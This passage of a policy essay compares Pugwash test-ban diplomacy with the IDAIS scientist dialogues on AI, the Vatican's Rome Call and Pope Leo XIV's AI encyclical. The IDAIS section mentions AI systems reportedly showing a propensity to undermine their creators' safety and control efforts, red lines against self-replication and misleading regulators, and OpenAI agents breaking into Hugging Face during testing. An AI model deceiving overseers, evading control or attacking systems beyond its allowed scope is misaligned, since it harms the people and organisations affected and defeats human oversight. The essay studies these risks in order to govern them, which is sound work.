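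Governments took up the idea within months. On 22 November Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that it deserved "careful consideration" (Hansard 1962). But he warned that the plan would need a very large number of boxes, that somebody would have to service them, and that the host country might interfere with the instruments, which he called "spoofing". Less than a month later the Soviet government had offered to accept three boxes, with access for international personnel. According to Hansard, a British minister replied that the boxes might help but could not remove the need for some on-site inspection.

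*Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963), a Federation of American Scientists newsletter, reports how the negotiators then haggled over the number of boxes and inspections. After refusing all inspections for a year, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three a year alongside the three boxes. The United States wanted at least seven to ten boxes and eight to ten inspections, though it later came down to seven. Witnesses told Congress that about 170 shallow Soviet earthquakes a year exceeded magnitude 4. Distant stations could definitely identify 20 of these and gather some evidence on another 75, which left 75 unexplained. Estimates of how much the boxes would improve identification ranged from 15 to 60 percent, too wide a range to settle how many inspections they could replace.

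The two sides never agreed on a number. Khrushchev later complained to Norman Cousins, an American editor who carried messages between the leaders, that conversations with Americans had led him to think three inspections would be enough. In unofficial and semi-official talks, a listener can mistake a private opinion for an offer.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground and so required no seismic black boxes or inspectors. The scientists at Pugwash had found a plausible way to narrow the dispute over verification, but the governments avoided that dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, and find that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor such tests to the standard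 the United States had demanded in 1963.

### What historians credit to Pugwash

British Pugwash (2025), one of the movement's own national branches, writes that the conferences have been "widely credited" with laying the foundations for the test ban, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Independent historians make narrower claims.

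Matthew Evangelista makes the best case for Pugwash in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which draws on Soviet archives and interviews. His most persuasive example is missile defence. From 1964, American scientists argued at Pugwash that missile defences would only prompt the other side to build more missiles. Their Soviet colleagues at first found it strange to object to a defensive weapon, but some were persuaded and took the argument home, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Evangelista thinks the structure of the Soviet state helped. A few scientists had access to the top leadership, and a leader who agreed with them could change policy quickly, though an uninterested one could just as easily ignore them.

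In 1992, Emanuel Adler traced the theory of arms control to strategists at American universities and at RAND, a research institute close to the US Air Force. In his account, they persuaded their own government first, and their ideas then reached Moscow by several routes, including Pugwash. This is mostly compatible with Evangelista's account, since Adler explains where the ideas came from and Evangelista explains how they spread between the two countries. But if Adler is right, a dialogue between rivals achieves little unless at least one government already has advisers who believe in what the scientists propose.

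More recent archival work, including a collection that Alison Kraft, Holger Nehring and Carola Sachse introduced in 2018, is more cautious than the early history, much of which came from participants. The files show that governments on both sides tried to steer the meetings. Soviet scientists travelled with official approval, and British officials who had distrusted Pugwash began to see a use for it. Some people at the time also had doubts about Pugwash. In October 1963, two months after the test ban, the Pugwash Conferences' *Pugwash Newsletter* included an item on outside opinion titled "Is Pugwash becoming Sterile?" Pugwash went on to share the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 and had a part in an assembly of Nobel laureates in 2026.

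A later experiment is stronger evidence that non-state bodies can help with verification. In 1986, during a Soviet pause in nuclear testing, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. American seismologists installed them that summer. Governments had argued about this kind of access for almost thirty years. The group obtained it only because the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to show that verification was possible.

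### Who convenes and pays for the AI dialogues

Four computer scientists started IDAIS in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, helped develop the first meeting with Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who later founded the Safe AI Forum, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The forum has organised the dialogues since. It is now independent of FAR.AI, although FAR.AI's chief executive sits on its board, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

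The known funding comes from Western donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $500,000 for the dialogues and $580,000 for the forum in 2024, both from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* records two grants to the forum totaling $1,167,513, and Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists another $450,000 for 2025 and 2026. These grants total about $2.7 million. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy have long paid for work on catastrophic risks from AI, and the dialogues have kept to those risks. The funders' priorities help to explain why the scientists have said much less about jobs or about countries that have little AI, though they don't make the scientists' conclusions wrong.

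### Five meetings and what they proposed

The first dialogue took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's summit on AI safety. IDAIS's own page, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, names 19 signatories, four of them from Chinese institutions. The signatories asked governments to register the most capable models and require independent audits, and asked developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

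In March 2024 the group met in Beijing and became more specific. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five "red lines", or limits that no AI system should cross:

- It should not be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- It should not act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- It should not substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
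- It should not be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- It should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four.

The scientists also described how to enforce the limits. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and national regulators would adopt matching rules. An international audit would check each country's rules, and countries that failed would lose access to global markets. The burden of proof would fall on developers, who would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. Robert Trager of Oxford, one of the signatories, had proposed a similar scheme the year before, modelled on civil aviation. The scientists' plan covers more of the six functions than any other non-state proposal described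 so far in this field, but governments would have to carry out nearly all of them.

Thirteen of the 24 people who signed in Beijing came from Chinese institutions. They included the chief executive of Zhipu AI, which develops large models, and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. No employee of an American frontier developer signed. The next day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. According to the organisers' own account, FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the officials "expressed enthusiasm".

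In September 2024 the dialogue moved to Venice, where the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, co-hosted it. The scientists called AI safety a "global public good" and asked states to agree in advance on how to handle an AI emergency. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, sets out their proposed safety assurance framework, under which developers would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross the Beijing red lines. The signatories also wanted more research into how to verify companies' and states' safety claims. They included, this time, Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, and the chief scientist of Zhipu AI.

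When the group met in Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories believed that some AI systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". That comes close to the fifth red line, which many of the same people had drawn sixteen months earlier. The signatories asked for mandatory safety evaluations before and after release, research into systems that are safe by design, and verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate the checking. The call for verifiable red lines improved on the Beijing text, which set no thresholds for terms such as "unduly" and "serious", so a developer and an inspector could disagree in good faith about whether a system had crossed a line.

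The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, with a research group at Oxford as co-host. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises its main warning, that within a year people with minimal technical capacity would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. The scientists asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, and to put these thresholds in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They wanted companies to check the identity of anyone using the most dangerous capabilities, and governments to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

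Under the London statement, which Tsinghua University published in full, each leading country would develop its own capacity to evaluate models and share information about threats with the others. The statement does not mention red lines or an international body to verify them. This is a retreat from the Beijing plan, but a sensible one if the aim is to find something the US and Chinese governments will accept. Neither government wants criminals to shut down its hospitals, so each gains from cooperating even if it distrusts the other. Agreeing to limit its own developers would be a much bigger concession for either government.

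Three months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The London signatories had worried mainly about terrorists, criminals and lone individuals, but these agents belonged to a developer that was testing them. The Beijing red line on cyberattacks fits the case better. Whether the agents crossed it depends on how serious the damage was, and the scientists had not named anyone to judge that.

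### Whether officials borrowed the wording

The official wording closest to that of IDAIS appeared in May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting. At a summit in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union declared that AI systems might pose severe risks if they could replicate themselves "without explicit human approval or permission". The Beijing statement has "without explicit human approval and assistance". The similarity suggests influence, but the researchers who later formed METR were already testing for autonomous replication in 2023, so the ministers' drafters may have found the idea elsewhere. China did not sign the Seoul statement, although many Chinese scientists had signed the Beijing one.

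China's leaders have begun to use some of the same vocabulary. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control", as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against the race to superintelligence. Analysts in DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford publication, call this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but they doubt that he meant what AI safety researchers mean by it. The day before Xi's statement, an essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal used a wider idea of human control, which included protecting human judgement in an age of AI.

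Even if Xi did mean the same thing, he may not have got the idea from IDAIS. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference reports that Zheng Nanning, a Chinese scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, was also warning about loss of control. Zheng did not sign any of the first four IDAIS statements, so he looks more like one of Adler's domestic advisers than someone passing on ideas from abroad.

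IDAIS is only one of several unofficial channels. The American Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a visit its group made to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss loss of control of AI, shortly before the American and Chinese presidents met. The two governments announced an official dialogue on AI that September, but nobody has shown that any particular unofficial meeting led to it.

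The dialogues' influence on government is easier to trace in Singapore. Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads the country's AI safety institute, signed the Beijing and Venice statements. Founders of IDAIS sit on the steering committee of a scientific exchange that Singapore organised in 2025 and 2026, and the second exchange produced the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A government has thus taken up the scientists' research agenda, although research priorities are much easier to accept than an international audit.

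### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Pugwash scientists advised governments that owned the weapons, so if Khrushchev and Kennedy had agreed on the black boxes, they could have ordered their officials to stop testing and let the technicians in. An American president who agreed to the Beijing red lines would still need a law or some other means of making OpenAI and Google comply. Governments might also hesitate to restrain companies they count on to win a race. In Adler's terms, AI scientists must persuade two governments and then hope that those governments can persuade the developers.

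IDAIS has dealt with this partly by inviting the developers. But Bowman is the only employee of a leading American developer who signed any of the first four statements, and his signature does not commit his company. Nobody from OpenAI, Google or Meta signed. The biologists of 1974 were in a better position than Pugwash or IDAIS in this respect, because they could stop the experiments themselves.

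Verification is harder too. A nuclear explosion sends out seismic waves that instruments abroad can detect, but training a model produces no comparable signal, although satellites can spot the data centre. The closest AI equivalent of a black box would be a tamper-proof device attached to the chips, which would let outsiders check how the owner was using them without seeing the model. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists several grants for prototypes. Macmillan's objections apply to these devices almost word for word, since a great many would be needed, somebody would have to maintain them, and the owners would have a motive to tamper with them.

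The history of seismology gives some reason for patience with such tools, since experts in 1963 underestimated what monitoring would soon achieve. It also suggests that better instruments won't settle the matter. Richards and Zavales point out that scientists could estimate how many tests a network would miss, but how many missed tests were acceptable was a political decision. The same division between technical estimates and political decisions will apply to hidden training runs.

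### How freely the participants can speak

Critics of track-two dialogue have long doubted that participants from an authoritarian state speak for themselves. During the Cold War, a US Senate subcommittee treated the Pugwash conferences as a vehicle for Soviet propaganda. Several Chinese signatories of the IDAIS statements are close to the state. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister, and two people who signed in Shanghai work for a research academy under China's industry ministry. A Chinese scientist who thought the Communist Party was a danger in AI could hardly say so in Beijing. Americans can speak more freely, but those who work for AI companies have signed confidentiality agreements and often own shares in their employer.

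The usual reply is that a channel to a government needs people the government trusts. A dissident might speak more frankly, but ministers would not read his report. Evangelista's history supports this, because the Soviet scientists who influenced the debate on missile defence were insiders.

The reply works for the dialogues as a channel, but not for the signatures on their statements. The head of a Chinese AI company would be unlikely to sign a text that the authorities opposed, so the Chinese signatures on the Beijing statement are some evidence of what China's government will tolerate. The American signatories didn't need their government's approval, so their signatures are good evidence of what some eminent scientists believe, but almost no evidence of what the United States would accept. The organisers report meetings with senior Chinese officials after the dialogues in Beijing and Shanghai,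 but no equivalent meetings with American officials, and none of the five dialogues took place in the United States.

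## The Rome Call for AI Ethics

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a pledge that the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body concerned mainly with medical ethics, launched on 28 February 2020. The other first signatories were Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and Italy's innovation minister. The president of Microsoft and an executive vice president of IBM signed for their companies, whereas the scientists at IDAIS could speak only for themselves. The Call is therefore a good test of whether moral authority can change what an AI company does.

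### Six principles and "algorethics"

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) covers ethics, education and rights in a few pages, and ends with six principles:

- Transparency: AI systems must "in principle" be explainable.
- Inclusion: AI must take account of the needs of all human beings.
- Responsibility: those who design and deploy AI must proceed with responsibility and transparency.
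- Impartiality: they must not create bias or act on it.
- Reliability: AI systems must work reliably.
- Security and privacy: AI systems must work securely and respect users' privacy.

The signatories also favoured a "duty of explanation", which would let people learn the logic and purpose behind an automated decision. They favoured new regulation for technologies that threaten human rights, such as facial recognition.

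The RenAIssance Foundation, the Vatican foundation that promotes the pledge, summarizes the principles more strictly in *The call*. Under this version, AI systems must be "understandable to all", and someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does. A company could satisfy the original text, which Microsoft and IBM signed, with an explanation that only its engineers can follow, but no maker of large language models could satisfy the summary, because even its own researchers cannot fully explain what the models do.

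Signatories commit to promoting "algorethics", a term associated with Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches the ethics of technology in Rome. At a briefing recorded in the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020), he argued that machines choose using numerical values, so people who want machines to respect ethical values must find a way to express those values in numbers. He also admitted that the most efficient algorithms are the ones people understand least. The Call uses "algorethics" more loosely, to mean considering ethics from the first stage of design.

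Benanti's more technical version runs into a problem that the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan described in 2016. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants from two groups. It might want a given score to mean the same chance of repayment in both groups. It might also want people who will repay to have the same average score in both groups, and people who will default to do so too. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no scoring method can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups repay at the same rate. Somebody has to decide which kind of impartiality matters most before a programmer can write it into code, and the Call gives no guidance on that.

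### Who has signed and who has not

Pope Francis set up the foundation in April 2021, and it has since gathered universities, religious leaders and a few more technology companies.

| Year | Main new signatories |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, FAO, Italy's innovation minister |
| 2022 | Eight universities, including Notre Dame, Florida, Johannesburg and Navarra |
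| 2023 | Jewish and Muslim leaders |
| 2024 | Cisco, the Archbishop of Canterbury, leaders of several Asian religions |
| 2025 | Qualcomm, Salesforce |
| 2026 | Smaller groups, such as the Roya Institute for Global Justice |

Facebook, Google and Amazon were not among the signatories at the launch (Fortune, 2020). As of late 2026, the RenAIssance Foundation has announced no signature from any of them, or from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI or any Chinese developer. Microsoft builds its own models and owns a large stake in OpenAI, but its signature does not commit OpenAI. The other corporate signatories mostly sell chips, networks and business software.

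*Moral Authority in a Technological World* (Yale Review of International Studies, 2025) reports that leaders from Meta, Google and OpenAI, which are absent from the Rome Call, attended a 2025 conference in Rome on AI and corporate governance, where Pope Leo XIV gave an address. Their attendance showed that the companies are willing to talk, but it did not commit them to anything.

### The extension to other faiths

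In January 2023 Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, of the council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, and Sheikh Al Mahfoudh Bin Bayyah, of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, signed the Call at the Vatican. FAO's *AI Ethics* (2023) records that Microsoft and IBM reaffirmed their commitment the same day. Pope Francis told the delegation, with asylum seekers in mind, that it was not acceptable to let an algorithm decide a person's life and fate. His statement is more specific than any of the Call's six principles, because an immigration ministry could tell whether it was complying.

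The organisers planned a second ceremony in Japan for that July, but it took place a year later, in Hiroshima. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) reports eleven religions, sixteen new signatories and more than 150 participants. *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), by the co-organiser Religions for Peace Japan, lists Buddhism, Shinto, Confucianism, Hinduism and Sikhism among the faiths that signed. The event also produced the *Hiroshima Addendum*, which applies the six principles to generative AI, which few people had used in 2020. In a separate appeal, the organisers called for an immediate end to all armed conflicts.

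The Holy See Press Office notes that 85 percent of the world's people identify with a religious tradition, and concludes that the Call is "representative of most people on the planet". This doesn't follow, because people who share a religion may disagree about AI, and there is no sign that anyone asked their views. Two of the organisers are close to governments, since the Chief Rabbinate is an Israeli state institution and the foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates is patron of the Abu Dhabi forum. Still, the wider membership makes it harder for a government to dismiss the Call as a Catholic or Western project.

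Qualcomm and Salesforce signed the Rome Call in 2025 at the Vatican's invitation, without a comparable multifaith gathering. The RenAIssance Foundation has not announced a joint agreement between several religions and an AI company since then.

### What a company promises by signing

The Call has no legal force, although FAO describes it as binding on its signatories. Even a moral obligation is hard to find in the original text, in which the sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote algorethics. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then the academy's president, told reporters that the Call was "not an official text of the Academy" but a document of shared commitments. It therefore lacks the standing of church teaching, even for a Catholic executive.

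The RenAIssance Foundation's *Join Us*, which gives the terms for joining, sets firmer duties. Applicants must not have adopted policies or taken actions incompatible with the principles. Once they join, they have four duties, two of which consist of promoting the Call. They must make concrete commitments to apply the principles, promote the Call and recruit others, publicise it in their own field, and report on what they have done. The foundation sets no deadline or format for the reports and names nobody to check them. It describes no audit, complaints procedure or means of expulsion.

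In the launch press release, reproduced in RenAIssance Foundation's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), Paglia describes signing as a commitment with consequences for the cost of developing and distributing products. No signatory appears to have said publicly that it changed or cancelled a product because of the Call.

The companies' own explanations suggest that they had little reason to change anything, because the pledge matched their existing policies. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told The Wall Street Journal (*Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics*, 2020) that the signature "affirms our commitment" to develop AI with a focus on ethics. IBM points out that the six principles also appear in its own Principles for Trust and Transparency, published in 2018.

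### IBM and the principle of impartiality

IBM's record on facial recognition is the most useful case to follow because the signatories had singled out that technology and outsiders had measured IBM's performance before the Call existed. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified people as male or female from a photograph. IBM's program misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and 0.3 percent of lighter-skinned men. After IBM released a new version, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 17 percent.

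IBM signed the Call in February 2020. That June its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. This may be the signatory product decision that best fits the Call, but Krishna didn't mention the Call in his letter. He was writing about racial justice, two weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis. He opposed the use of facial recognition for mass surveillance and racial profiling, and he appealed to IBM's own values and principles.

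Three years later, The Verge and Liberty Investigates, a British newsroom, reported that IBM had won a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics platform for Britain's Home Office. The platform would let police and immigration officials match photographs of faces against a database. IBM replied that it was not general-purpose facial recognition and could not take in video, which it would need to pick faces out of a crowd.

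IBM may well have kept its 2020 promise, which was narrower than many people assumed. Whether it has also kept to the principle of impartiality depends on how often the British system makes mistakes with different groups of people, and the foundation has no procedure for asking about this. According to IBM, it remained a signatory and reaffirmed its commitment in Hiroshima the following year. Buolamwini and her colleagues had no pledge from IBM and no authority over it, but they tested companies' systems on a set of photographs and published the error rates for each company. Their test is more likely than the Call to have changed an IBM product.

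### Whether codes of ethics change behaviour

The best-known experiment on a computing code of ethics found no effect. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill of North Carolina State University studied the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society that had just revised it for the first time since 1992. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios that each called for an ethical decision, on subjects including collecting user data, honesty towards customers and the duty to report a problem. They told some participants to consider the ACM code and gave a control group no such instruction. The groups' answers showed no statistically significant difference in any scenario, among either students or professionals.

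With 168 participants, the study could have missed a small effect. The scenarios were hypothetical, and some of the control group may already have known the code. The study also tested individuals who read a code, whereas a company that signs one in public has a reputation to protect and employees who can hold it to its commitments. Nobody seems to have replicated the experiment directly.

Related research on moral reminders is not encouraging either. In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that people who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a paid test. Ten years later, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues organised a replication across 19 laboratories with more than 4,600 participants, and found that trying to recall the commandments did not reduce cheating.

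Promises can make people more honest, however. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues had more than 21,000 people play a game in which they could evade tax and keep the money. They tested 21 honesty oaths, and ten of them raised tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The people who took an oath faced the temptation themselves minutes later, whereas an executive signs the Rome Call and an engineer might decide two years later whether a product is ready.

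A code of conduct may need enforcement to work inside an organisation. In 2010 Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño combined about thirty years of research on unethical decisions at work. After accounting for other influences, they found that having a code made no detectable difference, but employees made fewer unethical choices where the organisation enforced its code. Most of these studies relied on surveys, so the link may exist because well-run organisations both enforce their codes and have employees who behave more ethically. Even so, the findings give little reason to expect much from an unenforced code.

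### Ethics washing and the path to law

Critics call it ethics washing when a company adopts ethical language to improve its reputation and persuade legislators that they don't need to act. Fortune predicted that people would find the Call vague and unenforceable. It also noted that critics had accused the Partnership on AI, an industry group that already included Microsoft and IBM, of trying to weaken government regulation.

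Signing brings a company good publicity. In the RenAIssance Foundation's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025), Salesforce's president praises one of the company's products, Agentforce, as a trusted innovation. Paglia insisted in 2020 that the academy was not sponsoring anyone. But Catholic News Agency reported that a children's hospital owned by the Holy See announced a collaboration with IBM in the week of the launch. There is no evidence of a bargain, but an institution that judges companies should keep some distance from them.

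Bishop Antonio Staglianò, president of the Vatican's Pontifical Academy of Theology, is a harsh critic of ethics codes. Catholic News Service's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* (2026) reports his remarks to journalists in May 2026, a week before Pope Leo XIV published his encyclical on AI. Staglianò said that if the church organised a code of ethics, profit-driven technology giants "would manipulate it, bypass it and exploit it as they please". He would rather change the human heart. The Academy for Life still stands by its pledge, the Rome Call. In RenAIssance Foundation's *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026), the academy's new president, Renzo Pegoraro, finds "very strong confirmation" of the Call in the current debate.

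To show that the Call is ethics washing in the full sense, critics would need evidence that it delayed or weakened a law. Microsoft's conduct on facial recognition does not provide that evidence. Smith had been asking for legislation since 2018, and Washington State, where Microsoft has its headquarters, passed a law on government use of the technology a month after he signed the Call. The bill's sponsor was a state senator who also worked for Microsoft, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the bill as too permissive. Microsoft seems to have wanted a law it found acceptable, and it could pursue one with or without the Vatican's involvement.

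Defenders of pledges argue that pledges prepare the way for law, and the European Union's experience gives this argument some support. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, attacked the group's guidelines as ethics washing. He had helped to draft a list of red lines, including one against governments scoring their citizens, and by his account the group dropped the list under pressure from industry. Five years later the EU's AI Act banned social scoring, and its preamble cites the guidelines. The guidelines did not prevent a law and probably helped to shape it.

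However, the Commission had appointed that expert group and could propose legislation, much as the NIH could make the biologists' precautions conditions for grants. No body with such power commissioned the Rome Call. Its ideas have reached governments mainly through individuals. Benanti joined the UN's advisory body on AI in 2023 and soon afterwards became chair of an Italian government commission on AI and the media. Pope Francis recommended the Call to G7 leaders in June 2024. This resembles the route Haas described, in which experts carry their views into office, but it has little visible effect on the wording of laws.

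The "duty of explanation" shows how difficult it is to credit the Call with influencing later law. The AI Act entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, which is close to what the signatories wanted. But EU data protection law had required organisations to disclose the logic behind some automated decisions since 2018, so the Call's drafters may have borrowed this idea from legislators.

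## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI and the Vatican's AI commission

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical about artificial intelligence. It has more authority in the church than the Rome Call and discusses more fully who should govern AI, arguing that states should write the rules and churches should have a say. The Vatican set up an AI commission the same month. In October the Pope told a group of AI scientists that people already know many of the right principles but lack the institutions to apply them.

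### The Pope as teacher and as sovereign

An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching on a subject. Popes used to write encyclicals for bishops, but since the 1960s they have often addressed them to everyone. The Church expects Catholics to give the teaching serious respect, but an encyclical does not create law, even for them, and a Catholic engineer who ignored this one would be unlikely to face any penalty.

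Leo XIV dated the letter 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended factory workers and their unions. Leo XIV chose his papal name partly because he thinks AI poses a comparable challenge.

The Pope can also act through the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, which states treat as sovereign. It is legally distinct from Vatican City, the 44 hectares that Italy recognised as an independent state in 1929. For almost sixty years before that, the popes ruled no recognised territory, but the Holy See exchanged ambassadors and concluded treaties. It now has diplomatic relations with more than 180 states. It has been a permanent observer at the UN since 1964 and may speak in General Assembly debates but not vote.

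The Holy See can join treaties as a full party. It is a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, was a founding member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention. If states wrote a treaty on frontier AI, the Holy See could join it, which no scientists' network could do. At a UN meeting on 19 June, the delegation of the Holy See (2026) welcomed the work of the new scientific panel on AI and called rigorous assessment of risks "an act of responsibility" rather than an obstacle to progress.

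A treaty would bind the Holy See only in its own affairs, however, and nobody trains frontier models in Vatican City. The city state is a very small jurisdiction, but it has had its own AI guidelines since the start of 2025, according to The Pillar's *How are dioceses handling AI policies?* The guidelines forbid subliminal manipulation that could cause harm and let judges use AI for research but not to interpret the law. A separate commission is to propose laws for the city state.

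### Subsidiarity applied to technology companies

In paragraph 5 of *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Leo writes that states used to guide innovation, but that private and often transnational companies now drive it and have more resources than many governments.

Leo judges this mainly by the principle of subsidiarity, which he defines in paragraph 68. Higher authorities should protect and coordinate the work of individuals, families, local communities and the organisations between them and the state, without taking it over. Pius XI gave the principle its classic form in 1931, and Catholics have mostly used it to defend families and charities against an overbearing state. Leo also uses it this way, writing in paragraphs 69 and 70 that the state should intervene when necessary without permanently replacing other bodies, and that people should make decisions as close as possible to those affected.

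In paragraph 71 Leo applies subsidiarity to companies. He argues that the highest level in the digital world is the large technological and economic actors with "de facto power over the conditions of everyday life", rather than the state. When a company releases a chatbot that can write essays, teachers have to change the homework they set, although the company never consulted them. Subsidiarity in its older use would protect a school from an education ministry, and Leo extends it to protect the school from the company too, through independent checks, transparency about algorithms, fair access to data and ways to seek redress.

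In paragraph 102, Leo is concerned with decisions about work, credit and public services. A job applicant, for example, cannot choose the system an employer uses to sort applications. A libertarian could object that a company is not an authority because its customers can go elsewhere. That may be true of someone choosing a chatbot, but it is not true of the applicant. Leo's argument also supports the complaint that AI companies have no public mandate.

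Subsidiarity fits less easily with global rules, since it favours local decisions and frontier models are used across borders. Traditionally, though, it allows a higher level of authority to act when lower ones cannot do the job. In paragraph 64 Leo invites everyone to think of "more effective international institutions" that can protect the global common good while respecting the diversity of nations. He does not specify there what powers these institutions should have. Benedict XVI went further in a 2009 encyclical, calling for a world political authority with the power to make all parties comply.

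### Responsibility and oversight in chapter three

The third chapter deals with AI directly. Leo admits that anything he writes about it may soon be out of date, and that even developers have a limited understanding of how their systems work. He argues that AI is never morally neutral, because every system reflects choices about what to measure and what to ignore. A bank's scoring program can deny someone credit while appearing objective, and that person may have nobody to challenge about it. Leo therefore wants clear responsibility at every stage, from design to use, and someone who must justify decisions and repair any harm.

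In paragraph 107, Leo discusses alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. He doesn't think alignment is enough by itself, because whoever controls the systems would choose the values, and a "more moral AI" is not enough if a few people determine its morality. He wants open debate about the ethical frameworks that developers use, and political involvement that can slow things down. In paragraph 108, he suggests managing data as a shared good instead of leaving it entirely under private control.

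Leo's best-known phrase, that AI must be "disarmed", appears in paragraph 110. He means freeing it from monopoly control and from the race for military, commercial and geopolitical dominance, not abandoning it. The comparison with nuclear disarmament, which he drew in his speech at the launch, is inexact because a competitive mentality has no obvious equivalent to warheads, which negotiators can count and agree to dismantle.

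Comparing the encyclical with the six functions of a regime shows where Leo assigned the work and where he left it open.

| Function | What Leo asks for | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing facts | More research into how AI systems work (98) | Mainly scientists |
| Setting norms | Open debate about the values in AI (107) | Society as a whole |
| Making binding rules | Fair rules (72) and robust legal frameworks (106) | States and transnational institutions |
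| Verifying compliance | Independent checks (71) and oversight (106) | No particular body |
| Enforcing and remedying | Someone who must answer for decisions and repair harm (105) | No particular body |
| Representing those affected | A voice for communities, schools and religious institutions (72, 108) | States should secure it |

The encyclical leaves rule-making to public authorities. Paragraph 72 lists religious institutions alongside schools, universities and local associations, all of which should "have a voice". Leo wants them to be heard early, and in paragraph 109 he objects to confining communities to oversight after others have set the standards. But he claims no right for the church to approve or veto an AI system. In his speech at the launch, published as *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), he said that the church has no technical answers and does not seek to displace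 experts.

In his passages on governance, Leo sets no specific limits on AI systems, unlike the scientists who drew red lines in Beijing in 2024. He also does not say which models should need testing before release. He writes that speaking of the common good means "naming the new monopolies of AI", but he names no company there. A legislator could find good reasons to regulate in these passages, but not a draft law.

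### The Vatican's commission and its output

The new commission is called "interdicasterial" because several Vatican departments, known as dicasteries, share it. Cardinal Michael Czerny, a Canadian Jesuit who then headed the department for human development, requested it. According to Chicago Catholic (2026), he used a provision of the Vatican's constitution for matters on which departments need to consult each other often. The Pope approved the commission, and the Vatican announced it on 16 May. Fortune (2026) described it as the first single body to coordinate the Catholic Church's work on AI.

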